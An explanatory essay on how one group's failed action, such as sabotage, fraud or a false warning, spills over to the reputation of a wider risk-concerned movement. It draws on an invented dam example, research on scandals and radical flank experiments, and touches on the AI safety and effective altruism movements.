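# How one failed action affects the reputation of a whole risk-concerned movement

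## What reputational spillover is and how it is measured

Reputational spillover is a change in how people judge an uninvolved group because of what another group or person did. One charity's fraud can cut donations to honest charities, and one firm's accident can send customers to its rivals. *Goofus or Gallant?* (Han, Pollock and Paruchuri, 2023) lists reputation, share prices, resources and opportunities among the things a bystander may lose or gain through someone else's misconduct. Most research on the subject deals with companies and politicians.

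Spillover can also affect a risk-concerned movement, meaning the people and organisations that publicly warn about the same large danger, such as climate change, engineered diseases, nuclear war or advanced AI, whether or not they coordinate. These movements have particular reason to worry about spillover because the danger lies partly in the future, so most listeners cannot check the warning and have to decide whether to believe the person giving it. Anyone can join by repeating the warning, and careful members have little control over who acts in the movement's name.

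### Assimilation and contrast

In an invented example, three groups warn that an old dam above a valley may burst. The Valley Institute publishes engineering reports, River Watch holds marches, and Dam Alarm blocks the road to the power station. They share no staff or money. One night two members of Dam Alarm break into the control room and wreck the equipment.

Spillover is the change in the reputations of the two groups that took no part in the break-in. Residents also think worse of Dam Alarm now, but that is ordinary damage to an offender. Suppose trust in River Watch drops from 50 to 40 per cent because residents take its marchers for the same sort of people. This is assimilation, in which an uninvolved group comes to look like the offender. Trust in the Valley Institute might meanwhile rise from 50 to 56 per cent because its engineers look sober beside saboteurs, an effect called contrast.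 A single break-in can cause both, and a pollster who averaged the two groups would report a two-point fall and miss the larger, opposite changes in each.

The terms come from psychology, where Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, use them for the direction in which context shifts a judgement. In their account, a person judging something forms a mental picture of it and a standard to compare it with. If the picture includes the offender, the judgement gets worse. If it doesn't, the offender may become part of the standard, which makes almost anyone else look good by comparison.

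An early test used the Barschel affair, a West German scandal whose culprits were all Christian Democrats. In *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, Bless and Schwarz (1991) asked 32 students with no party preference to rate politicians' trustworthiness on an 11-point scale. Half of the students first named people involved in the scandal. They rated politicians in general as less trustworthy than the other students did (3.4 against 5.0), but rated three well-known politicians with no part in the affair as more trustworthy (5.6 against 4.9). The evidence is thin because each average comes from only eight students, and the rise for the three named politicians was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. In *Reducing context effects by adding context information*, Bless, Igou and colleagues later found the same pattern, and both effects shrank when people also had other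 relevant politicians in mind.

If people judge movements the way they judge politicians, a scandal should hurt "the dam people" as a category but spare, or even help, a group that residents know by name. Groups they don't know would fare worse. Bless and Schwarz expected assimilation for unknown politicians, because someone who knows nothing about a politician can judge them only by the category, but they did not test this.

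### Four kinds of failed action

The break-in is an example of violence or sabotage, one of four ways Dam Alarm could fail. The group could also issue a wrong warning, such as announcing that the dam will burst by spring when it doesn't. An insider could commit misconduct, such as the treasurer stealing donations. Dam Alarm could also botch a use of authority, for example if the county let one of its engineers order evacuations and the engineer emptied the valley because of a misread gauge.

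These are worth distinguishing because they give an observer different information. A wrong warning is partly evidence about the dam, so a resident who becomes less worried after it may be reasoning well, especially if all three groups relied on the same measurements. The treasurer's theft is not evidence about the dam. Sabotage gives residents a reason to fear the people who believe the warning, and a bungled evacuation gives officials a reason not to appoint more people who believe it.

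Researchers have found that the type of failure matters for companies too. Han and colleagues argue that uninvolved organisations gain when observers blame only the offender and lose when observers see a problem that many organisations share. They argue that the nature of the misconduct helps determine which view observers take. In *On the tip of the brain*, Paruchuri, Pollock and Kumar found that a crisis caused by one firm's lack of capability improved its rivals' reputations. I would be cautious about applying that result to movements, because a rival firm sells a substitute, while River Watch and Dam Alarm give the same warning.

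### Five things that may change

"The movement lost credibility" can mean at least five things. The table gives invented figures, as percentages of the valley's residents, from before and after the break-in.

| What may change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the offender (Dam Alarm) | 40 | 15 |
| Trust in other groups (the Valley Institute) | 50 | 56 |
| Support for the dam-safety movement | 55 | 45 |
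| Belief that the dam is dangerous | 60 | 63 |
| Support for paying to repair it | 52 | 52 |

These numbers are consistent because residents can dislike the movement more while worrying more about the dam. The break-in put the dam on the front page, and some residents read about its cracks for the first time. Someone would call the episode a disaster if they looked only at the third row, but might call it a success if they looked only at the fourth.

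In real polls, too, support for a movement can fall further than concern about its cause, though the difference is less clear-cut. In 2022 and 2023, activists from the German group Last Generation glued themselves to roads. The share of Germans who supported the climate and environmental movement was 68 per cent in 2021, 34 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in early 2024, according to More in Common's *Die Stimmung vor der Europawahl*, a survey of 2,256 people. Between 2021 and 2024, support fell by 17 points, while worry about climate change fell by 8. Clean Energy Wire's *Support for climate movement halves as Germans reject street blockades* reported that polls in 2023 still showed strong public support for the move to a low-carbon economy, although 85 per cent of people thought that climate protests often went too far. These polls cannot show whether the blockades caused the fall, or whether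 they helped moderate groups in some other way (the radical flank effect).

### The public and elites

Residents and elites (officials, legislators, funders, journalists and senior experts) both judge a movement, and a few elites can harm it more than thousands of voters can. If the county's one large foundation stops answering the Valley Institute's letters, the Institute may close even if its poll numbers are rising.

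It is less clear whether elites also *react* differently. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled experiments run in parallel on political elites and ordinary citizens, and found a statistically significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that this finding held up in many robustness tests. The finding is a reason not to assume that experts are immune to guilt by association. It is weaker evidence that the two audiences are alike, because small samples can hide real differences and the experiments covered political behaviour in general, not spillover. Elites also tend to know more of the groups by name, which on Bless and Schwarz's reasoning should make contrast more likely among them, though this is a tentative inference.

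### The AI safety movement and effective altruism

It is much less obvious who is uninvolved in the AI safety movement than it was in the valley. The movement is a loose set of researchers, charities, campaigners and company staff who warn of severe harm from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces its origins to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human existence, and notes the heavy influence of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Effective altruism funds and staffs much AI safety work, but it also has other causes. Respondents to the *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* ranked AI risks and global poverty highest, followed by biosecurity and animal welfare. Many people also work on AI safety without being effective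 altruists. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, described AI safety as a field with its own institutions, whose student groups were often displacing those of effective altruism.

Outsiders may not follow these distinctions. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay from inside the community, describes people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety, and predicts that "smart people" will connect the two anyway. The connection has some basis in funding. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, although there was also new money from other sources, including an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Reputation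 also matters a lot within the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography that found a close-knit community that relies on trust and reputation and has outsized influence on policy. Researchers can at least ask about the two movements separately in surveys, as Rethink Priorities did in 2025 when its *Wave 2 of Pulse* measured awareness of effective altruism and concern about AI among some 5,600 American adults.

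### What before-and-after polls can show

The most common evidence for spillover is a pair of polls, one from before a scandal and one from after. In the River Watch example, trust fell from 50 to 40 per cent, and the break-in was assumed to be the cause. A real pollster has only the numbers, and interpreting them requires knowing how trust changed in the years before.

| Invented history | Four yearly polls before | Trend predicts | Poll after | Left to explain |
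|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline | 80, 70, 60, 50 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Almost level | 53, 52, 51, 50 | 49 | 40 | −9 |
| Steep decline, milder drop | 80, 70, 60, 50 | 40 | 44 | +4 |

In the top row, River Watch was already losing ten points a year, and the break-in changed nothing. In the middle row, nine of the ten points lost need an explanation, and spillover is a good candidate. In the bottom row, trust fell by six points, which a newspaper would certainly report as damage, but River Watch did better than its trend, which would suggest contrast.

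Statisticians call the full version of this comparison an interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation. With time T counted from the event, it reads:

Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·X + b3·T·X

Y is the level of trust, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The trend before the event is b0 + b1·T, the sudden jump is b2, and any change in slope afterwards is b3. For the top row, b1 is −10 and there is no sign of a jump. Analysts cannot tell a jump from a change in slope with only one poll after the event, so they need several polls on each side. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise analysts to decide in advance what shape of effect they expect, since choosing the shape after seeing the data makes it easy to mistake chance for an effect.

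The estimated effect of Watergate on trust in government depends on what trend is assumed without the scandal. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) gives the share of Americans who trusted Washington to do what is right at least most of the time: 77 per cent in 1964, then 65, 62, 54 and 53 per cent in the two-yearly polls up to 1972, and 36 per cent in 1974. The last drop was 17 points, but trust had already been falling by an average of six points every two years. If that average decline had continued, the 1974 figure would have been 47 per cent, which leaves 11 points unexplained. If trust had instead fallen by one point, as it did between 1970 and 1972, 16 points would be unexplained. Trust fell more than either trend would predict, but the worsening economy may account for some of the difference. The fall is also not pure spillover, because the offenders were running the government.

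A comparison group helps separate the effect of a failed action from the effects of other events at the same time. If trust in the valley's hospital also fell by nine points that year, residents had probably become less trusting of institutions in general, and the break-in is a poor explanation for River Watch's loss.

### Panels, experiments and historical cases

In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people twice, so they can see who changed their mind and know that the results didn't shift because the second poll reached a different mix of people. *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate* used a panel of 559 Austrians interviewed before and just after a scandal broke late in the 2017 election campaign. Trust in other politicians fell among the tainted candidate's supporters who knew a lot about the scandal. An ordinary poll could not have shown this, because after a scandal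 many former supporters no longer say they were supporters. But the panel had no comparison group unaffected by the scandal, so it cannot separate the scandal's effect from the effects of other events in the last weeks of the campaign.

Random assignment solves that problem. If chance alone decides who reads about the break-in, a difference between readers and non-readers comes from the reading. But the answers are still hard to interpret. In Bless and Schwarz's experiment, the same scandal lowered or raised students' trust in politicians in general, depending on the order of the questions. Students who rated the three named politicians first, and rated them well because of the scandal, then gave politicians in general 5.5, against 4.1 from students who had not been thinking about the scandal. Halmburger, Baumert and Rothmund found something similar in four experiments with invented news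 reports of a politician's crime. Trust in politicians as a whole fell directly only in a study that did not ask about the offender. In two studies that did ask, the researchers found only an indirect effect, through trust in the offender. Perhaps people who can blame the offender directly blame other politicians less.

Questionnaire answers also have no real consequences for the people giving them. Incerti (2020), in *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, pooled experiments on how voters treat corrupt candidates. Corruption lowered a candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments with imaginary elections, but by about zero in field experiments with real ones. Incerti warns that the field figure may be too low, since many voters probably never took in the information, but the gap is still large. These results concern the offenders themselves, but survey estimates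 of the effects on bystanders could be just as inflated. Experiments with real stakes are therefore stronger evidence, and a few exist. The six studies in *Once bitten, twice shy* included actual donations to charity, and people who had seen a betrayal were less willing to trust a new organisation if it shared a group label with the betrayer.

Historical cases can follow a movement for ten years or show how a minister decided whom to invite to a meeting, which none of these methods does. They are the main source of evidence on elites, who leave behind letters, budgets and minutes. They are also the main source on collective reputation, which is what people expect of a group's members when they know little about each one, and which may take years to change. Their weakness is selection. Historians and journalists write about the failures that seemed to bring a movement down, and hardly anyone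 records a treasurer's embezzlement that had no effect on neighbouring groups. Famous cases therefore tend to make spillover look more common and larger than it is.

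## How audiences extend blame from one organisation to others

A valley resident who hears about the break-in at the dam learns something about two members of Dam Alarm. To blame River Watch as well, the resident has to put those two people in a category, such as "protesters", draw a conclusion from the break-in about protesters in general, and then apply it to River Watch's marchers.

Which groups come under suspicion depends on how an observer categorises the culprits. A resident who sees them as protesters will suspect River Watch but not the engineers at the Valley Institute. One who sees them as "people who go on about the dam" will suspect both groups, and one who sees them as burglars will suspect neither. Whether the suspicion spreads also depends on diagnosticity, which is how much an observer thinks one fact reveals about another. If the resident believes that protesters generally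 despise the law, the break-in looks like a sample of what any of them might do. If the resident hears that the two culprits were drunk and had a grudge against the dam's manager, the break-in reveals very little about anyone else.

Paruchuri and Misangyi, in *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, argue that when a company reveals accounting irregularities, investors suspect its whole industry and also judge how likely each of the other firms is to have done the same. They tested this in the stock market, using 725 large American firms and 84 such announcements in 2004. They predicted that an industry would suffer more when the offender was well known, and less when the offender had fired people over it or faced a government investigation, because investors could then blame particular individuals. Among the innocent firms, they expected those with strong governance to suffer less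 and familiar ones to suffer more. The results broadly supported these predictions.

The prediction about familiar firms seems to conflict with the Barschel experiment, in which the politicians students knew by name seemed to gain from the scandal. This may be because the students had to rate each politician in turn, while investors choose which firms to worry about and start with those that come to mind. A famous group might therefore do well when people stop to judge it, but badly when they are only looking for someone to suspect. This is a guess, but it suggests that fame may not reliably protect a moderate group.

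Share prices are also an imperfect measure of blame. After an accident at one chemical company, shares in others fall too. One explanation is that investors expect stricter regulation, which they can do without thinking the other companies did anything wrong. Paruchuri and Misangyi think this explanation is unlikely in their own data, since rules against financial misconduct rarely target a single industry. In the valley, though, a foundation that fully trusts the marchers might still stop funding River Watch because it expects the county to ban marches.

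### The Skandia scandals

Customers show distrust more directly when they withdraw their money from a company. Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve (2009), in *Undeserved Loss*, studied Swedish mutual funds after scandals at the insurer Skandia over executives' bonuses and company flats. According to Paruchuri and Misangyi's summary, withdrawals rose at firms that resembled Skandia but had no part in the scandals. Jonsson and colleagues describe this as a "contagion of judgment" from guilty organisations to others that people see as related.

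The other firms had not set Skandia's bonuses or handed out its flats, and what an insurer pays its executives doesn't affect the value of the shares in another company's fund. Customers may still have had reason to distrust those firms, because a saver can't see how a fund company behaves in private, and its resemblance to a company that misbehaved may be the only clue available. People who hear a warning about a distant danger are in much the same position.

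The resemblance helps to distinguish guilt by association from other explanations. A bad year for shares or a general loss of faith in finance would have driven customers away from funds of every kind, whereas guilt by association should do the most harm to the firms most like the offender.

### Generalising from similarity and from theory

In *How Inductive and Deductive Generalization Shape the Guilt-by-Association Phenomenon Among Firms*, Ivana Naumovska and Edward Zajac distinguish two ways observers extend blame. In inductive generalisation, observers start from the case and suspect organisations that resemble the offender. In deductive generalisation, they start from a theory about what causes misconduct and suspect any organisation that fits it.

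Similarity to the offender and existing beliefs about a group predict different victims. Suppose many valley residents believe that students are reckless and that River Watch is full of students. If two retired plumbers from Dam Alarm carry out the break-in, similarity gives residents no special reason to suspect students. But residents who hold those beliefs will think worse of River Watch than of a pensioners' group that resembles Dam Alarm just as much, because after the break-in they are looking for the next saboteur and expect it to be a student. Naumovska and Zajac call this extra loss a recipient effect.

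Suppose the culprits are students. Residents who already expect such behaviour from students can explain it that way, without wondering whether there is something wrong with protest groups. They therefore place little blame on a protest group of pensioners. This is a transmission effect, in which less blame spreads to other groups of the same kind when the offender fits a stereotype.

Naumovska and Zajac tested both predictions on companies that had joined American stock markets through reverse mergers, in which a private firm merges with an empty listed one. The stereotype was that Chinese firms are dishonest. When a reverse-merger firm was accused, they measured how much the share prices of unaccused ones moved beyond what would normally be expected in the three days around the accusation. INSEAD Knowledge's *When American Firms Misbehave, Chinese Companies Pay the Price* gives the averages.

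| Reverse-merger firms not accused | Average abnormal change in share price |
|---|---|
| All firms | −0.175% |
| Chinese firms | −0.272% |
| Non-Chinese firms | −0.149% |
| All firms, when the accused was Chinese | −0.026% |
| All firms, when the accused was not Chinese | −0.224% |

The second and third rows show the recipient effect, and the last two show the transmission effect. The losses are small for any one firm. An average fall of 0.175 per cent costs a company worth $100 million about $175,000. But investors were acting on a mistaken theory, since most of the accused firms were American and the Chinese reverse-merger firms had better financial reporting than the others. The recipient effect was also larger when newspapers had just published more negative coverage of China.

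The main worry for a risk-concerned movement is the theory that frightening warnings drive people to violence. A resident who believes this will suspect the Valley Institute after the break-in, although its engineers have never marched or blocked a road. Careful behaviour makes the Institute look less like Dam Alarm, which helps against blame based on similarity, but not against blame based on the belief that warnings themselves cause violence.

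### When a failure seems common

Another weakness of similarity as an explanation is that a close resemblance can lead to either assimilation or contrast. In *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover* (2026), Chang and Rim tested Han and colleagues' idea that bystander organisations suffer when observers see a problem as shared. They ran two experiments, each with 209 people, about an invented solar panel company, BrightMingle. In the first, all participants read that BrightMingle had claimed 32 per cent efficiency for panels that achieved only 13 per cent. Beforehand, one third had read an article saying that such deception was widespread in the industry, and another third had read that BrightMingle had done it before.

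The participants then rated the cause on a seven-point scale running from BrightMingle's own failings to the industry's. Compared with people who read only the main story, those who had read about a widespread problem rated the cause 0.60 points closer to the industry, and those who had read about BrightMingle's record rated it 0.67 points closer to the company. The more people blamed the industry, the less they trusted other solar companies. The second experiment replaced the lie with a technical failure, in which the panels' efficiency dropped from 32 to 12 per cent within a year. Reading about a widespread problem then shifted ratings 1.51 points towards the industry, and reading about the company's record shifted them 0.53 points towards the company. A company's bad record can therefore protect other companies in its industry, although it makes things worse for the company itself.

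Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows that both results are what a sensible observer would produce. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the valley's protest groups share a culture that tolerates sabotage. If they do, the chance of a break-in by Dam Alarm in any year is 30 per cent, and if they don't, it is 5 per cent. After a break-in, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a shared culture:

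(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%

A resident who has read that sabotage is common among such groups might start at 50 per cent instead, and would end at about 86 per cent. But if Dam Alarm is known to be dangerous and has a 30 per cent chance of breaking in regardless of what the other groups are like, the break-in is no evidence about them, and a starting estimate of 20 per cent doesn't change.

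The experiments call for caution for two reasons. First, the article about a widespread problem told people that other solar companies were cheating, so their lower trust in those companies was a response to information about them rather than guilt by association. Second, Chang and Rim conclude that attribution fully explains the effect on trust because the remaining effect was not statistically significant. In the first experiment, though, attribution accounted for a loss of 0.16 points of trust, and the remaining loss was 0.26 points. With about 70 people in each group, the remainder could be zero, but it could also be the larger part of the effect.

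### Close-knit groups and moral reputations

Blame should also spread further in a group that looks like a single unit, a quality psychologists call entitativity. In experiments in 2002, Crawford, Sherman and Hamilton found that people more readily applied one member's traits to other members when the group seemed close-knit. Outsiders have reason to see a movement this way when its groups share funders, offices and staff. The AI safety movement may be vulnerable to this spread of blame, given the ethnography that found its researchers to be a close-knit community, although the effect depends on how the movement looks to outsiders.

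Charities and campaign groups may face a stricter moral standard than companies do. A good moral reputation could protect an organisation after a scandal, or it could make the reaction worse by raising expectations that the organisation then betrays. In experiments on consumers' reactions, Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions*, found support for the second possibility, as ethical failures drew more negative reactions when a nonprofit committed them. *Expectancy violations after moral transgressions* reports more mixed results, in which nonprofits did not provoke significantly more vengeful comments online than firms did. People may well be disappointed in a charity without wanting revenge on it.

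These studies concern only the offending charity, but the extra disappointment could plausibly spread to other charities if people trust charities because they assume good people run them. In *Trust in charities, and why it matters*, Lalák and Harrison-Byrne (2019) found that the best predictor of trust in charities among 750 British adults surveyed was the belief that charities are ethical and honest, closely followed by the belief that they are well run. An incompetent charity might therefore harm other charities almost as much as an unethical one.

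### The Oxfam scandal

In February 2018 The Times reported that staff of Oxfam GB, one of Britain's largest aid charities, had paid for sex in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, and that the charity had covered it up. Oxfam had investigated in 2011 and reported sexual misconduct to its regulator, but did not say that aid recipients, including children, might have been involved. In *The Credibility of International Non-Governmental Organizations (INGOs) and the Oxfam Scandal*, Clarke calls it the most significant scandal to hit British civil society in more than 50 years.

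The Oxfam scandal is an imperfect test of spillover because many of the other aid agencies were implicated themselves. It soon spread to Save the Children UK and several more charities, largely because of how their own staff had behaved. Sight Magazine reported a survey in which about 20 leading global charities disclosed that more than 120 staff had lost their jobs over sexual misconduct in the previous year. Readers were therefore learning about Oxfam and about how common the problem was at the same time. On Chang and Rim's account, blame should have spread to aid agencies as a category, and part of it would have been deserved.

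The polls agree less neatly than that.

| Poll | Before | After (early 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| British trust in charities in general | 60% (autumn 2017) | 54% |
| British trust in overseas aid charities | 40% (autumn 2017) | 36% |
| British trust in charities, average out of 10 | 5.7 (2016) | 5.5 |
| Australian trust in Australian aid charities, average out of 10 | late 2017 | 0.2 lower |

The first two rows come from nfpSynergy, a consultancy that regularly polls about 1,000 people in Britain. With samples of that size, chance can easily produce a gap of about four points between two polls, so the six-point fall was probably real, but the four-point fall might not have been. The size of a fall also depends heavily on the starting point. According to nfpSynergy's *Trust in Charities and the Overseas Development Sector*, 54 per cent was very close to the figure for August 2017, six months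 before the scandal. Trust had risen in the autumn and then returned to its earlier level. It has also varied widely over the years, from 70 per cent in 2010 to 47 per cent in 2015, according to Civil Society's *Think tank survey reveals most and least trusted types of charity* (2018).

UK Fundraising's *Public trust falls in overseas aid & development charities, nfpSynergy figures show* (2018) reported that trust in most other types of charity held steady, and commentators concluded that the damage had largely stayed within overseas aid. This is the pattern we would expect if people extend blame to similar organisations. Yet trust in "charities in general" fell by more than trust in aid charities did, which can't happen if people answer the general question by averaging the types. Lalák and Harrison-Byrne found that 56 per cent of people trusted charities in general, while the average for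 more than 100 individual charities was 69 per cent. They suggest that the word "charities" brings to mind whichever ones have recently been in the news. The Barschel experiment showed a similar gap between trust in "politicians" and trust in named politicians.

The Oxfam scandal may not have caused even the general fall in trust. The Presidents Club, a men-only fundraising dinner where hostesses reported harassment, had been in the news weeks earlier. But trust dropped faster among older people, who were also far more likely to remember the reports about Oxfam and other aid agencies, which suggests that coverage of charity scandals mattered. Older people differ from younger ones in many other ways, but a general change of mood would not obviously produce this pattern.

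The Australian comparison is closer to a strict test of spillover, because no Australian charity took part in the Haiti scandal. *Has the Haiti scandal caused a collapse in trust in Australian NGOs?* (Wood 2018) reports two surveys of how far Australians trusted Australian charities that do aid work in poorer countries. The first covered more than 1,000 people in late 2017, and the second covered another 500 in March 2018. Average trust was 0.2 points lower in the second survey on a scale from 0 to 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier research suggested that trust had already been drifting down before the scandal, so a rising trend is unlikely to have masked the scandal's effect.

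Wood also checked whether Australians had failed to connect Oxfam with aid charities in general. A further 500 people, chosen at random, answered a version of the question that named Oxfam as an example. This resembles Bless and Schwarz's method, and it was the only randomised part of any of these polls. The answers did not differ significantly from those to the ordinary question in 2018. They did differ significantly from the 2017 answers, but both the date and the wording were different, and Wood was unsure how to interpret the result.

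Trust in Australia may have fallen even though the change was not statistically significant. If Australians' answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which would be fairly typical for such a scale, the result fits anything from a tiny rise to a fall of nearly half a point. The difference between the two countries may also be largely an illusion. The regulator's own British survey, the Charity Commission's *Trust in Charities, 2018* (2018), covered 2,059 adults in February, just after the scandal broke. SCVO, a Scottish voluntary-sector body, reported that their average score was 0.2 points lower than in 2016. The fall in Australia was the same size, although the British one took place over two years and concerned all charities. A fall from 60 to 54 per cent looks larger partly because a small shift in opinion can move many people across the line between trusting and not trusting.

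### Officials and donors after Oxfam

Officials punished only Oxfam GB financially, but they scrutinised the whole aid sector. Britain's aid ministry, which had been giving Oxfam GB £22 million a year, temporarily stopped it from applying for more, as did the European Commission. The Charity Commission investigated how charities across the sector protected people from abuse, and a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into the whole aid industry. Clarke reports that the committee wanted Bond, the umbrella body for British aid charities, to have its members publish yearly figures on abuse, and that Bond refused to act as a regulator. Officials had better grounds for generalising than most newspaper readers did, since reports of sexual exploitation by aid workers went back to 2002, but well-run agencies still faced new demands because of what others had done.

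In the six months after the Haiti scandal broke, Oxfam lost as many regular givers as it would normally lose in a year, according to Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018). Some donors also blamed separate organisations abroad that use the Oxfam name. Bekkers (2018) counted 1,700 donors who cancelled in the Netherlands, only 0.5 per cent of donors there, and 715 in Hong Kong.

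It is much less clear whether charities with other names lost money. Clarke notes that the Sport Relief telethon raised £38 million in March 2018, against £55 million in 2016, and that total giving in Britain fell from £10.3 billion to £10.1 billion in a year. He suggests that the scandal, together with general fatigue, may have cost charities about £200 million. These are before-and-after figures with no trend or comparison group, and a 2 per cent fall in national giving could have many causes.

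Xu (2022), in *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, studied many scandals instead of one and found the opposite. Xu used news coverage to identify sudden blows to a charity's reputation, and compared mission statements to find the charities most like it. Donations to these similar charities rose. The effect did not appear when Xu grouped charities by conventional sector, which suggests that donors wanted a close substitute for the charity they had left. Investors who know an industry in detail may behave the same way. *When an Industry Peer Is Accused of Financial Misconduct*, a study of American software firms, argues that sophisticated investors sort firms into finer categories and buy more shares in the accused firm's closest competitors. In the valley, a foundation that knows the three groups well might respond to the break-in by giving Dam Alarm's grant to River Watch.

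## When a radical act raises support for moderate groups

American donors in the 1960s may have reacted to radical civil rights groups in much the same way, by giving more money to moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines collected income figures from 1952 to 1970 for seven civil rights organisations, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. He found that moderate Black organisations received more money as radical ones emerged, contrary to the prevailing view that militant Black activists had caused a "white backlash" against the whole movement. According to a review of his book in Southern Changes, he argued that the radical alternatives led white people to support moderates they had once called radical.

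Haines named this the radical flank effect, defined in *Radical Flank Effects* as the harm or benefit that radical groups' actions bring to the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate groups. Whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate its aims, language and tactics seem to outsiders, so the same march could be radical in one decade and moderate in the next. The effect is a form of contrast when the moderates' reputation improves and a form of assimilation when it gets worse.

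The funding figures are weak evidence that radical action raised support for moderate groups. Haines admitted that the figures have many gaps, and donors had other reasons to give more to civil rights groups in the 1960s. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, add that the moderates' success could instead have led to the radical action, since activists who see a moderate rival winning all the attention may turn to radical tactics to get noticed.

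### How contrast works

Suppose two valley residents score how extreme each group's tactics are, from 0 to 100. Both give River Watch's marches 30 and Dam Alarm's road blockades 60, and both raise Dam Alarm's score to 90 after the break-in. The first resident compares River Watch with Dam Alarm, so River Watch goes from seeming half as extreme as Dam Alarm to a third as extreme. The second thinks only of "dam protesters" and averages the two groups, so the average rises from 45 to 60. River Watch now looks better to the first resident and worse to the second, although it has done nothing new.

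Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments to find out which reaction is more common. In the first, 1,116 Americans read about two animal rights groups. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and, separately, its demands. Some participants read that its members marched peacefully, while others read that they blocked traffic and threw animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and that some advocated violence against farmers. The group demanded either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals for food. Everyone read the same description of the second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations with singing, chanting and speeches.

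Support for People Against Cruelty to Animals averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had first read about radical tactics, and 5.01 among people who had read about peaceful ones. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used two climate groups. The radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 among people who read about these tactics and 69.3 among those who read about peaceful ones. The people who read about radical tactics were also slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or go to its events.

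Psychologists use Cohen's d to compare results measured on different scales. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. Cohen's d is about 0.14 in both experiments. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive of the moderates about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

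The other answers fit the yardstick explanation. After reading about stone-throwing, people rated the moderate climate group's tactics as less radical (14.9 out of 100, against 19.1) and identified with the group more (59.0 against 53.8). But the researchers measured these opinions and did not manipulate them, so people may have identified with the group because they already supported it. There was also slight evidence of assimilation. Part of the moderates' gain seemed to come from people thinking that other people approved of the group, and once the researchers removed that part, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative.

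### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson and colleagues found little evidence for an argument activists often make, that extreme demands help moderates by widening the range of ideas people consider reasonable (known as shifting the Overton window). Radical demands did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either of their two experiments, although people in the first identified with it slightly more.

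Readers did notice the demands. In the animal rights experiment, radical demands cut support for the group that made them from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused (3.94 to 2.99). Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats tactics as better evidence than demands, because a group can word its demands to suit its image, whereas a blockade is something it has done.

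The contrast may also raise support most when the two groups want similar things. When the first animal rights group had moderate demands, its radical tactics raised support for the other group by 0.42 points. When its demands were radical too, the gain was only 0.05. Chance could explain this difference, but the climate experiment found a weaker version of the same pattern, with gains of 5.1 points out of 100 when the demands were moderate and 2.6 when they were radical. If the pattern is real, River Watch would gain most from a Dam Alarm that wanted the same repairs but used much more radical tactics.

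Even so, the moderates gained much less support than the radicals lost. Radical tactics lowered support for the animal rights group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24. A movement with one radical and one moderate group would therefore have less support on average than a movement with two peaceful groups.

### Experiments on the cause itself

Two of the same researchers had earlier published seemingly opposite results. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. They defined extreme protest as action that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protest made people identify less with the causes. The dilemma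 is that such protests also attract the attention that movements need.

The two sets of results are compatible if we look at what people were judging. In the later experiments, readers could favor a separate, named moderate group, an option people don't have when they hear about a movement only through its extreme protesters.

The damage to the cause may also be smaller than the 2020 experiments suggest. Simpson and colleagues found no drop in support for climate policies, or in personal plans such as eating less meat, among people who had read about radical tactics. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a property.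 The extreme protest could turn people against the activists. The researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action, though experiments of this size could miss a small drop.

### An independent test and a failed replication

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) designed similar experiments in *The Radical Flank* before Simpson and colleagues published theirs. In the first, 485 British people read one of three versions of a fake news article about two groups campaigning for greener catering at a university. Both groups were peaceful in one version and violent in another. In the third, the main group was peaceful while the other harassed people and injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful main group was 4.12 out of 7 when the other group was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. The effect size was 0.50, more than three times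 what Simpson and colleagues found.

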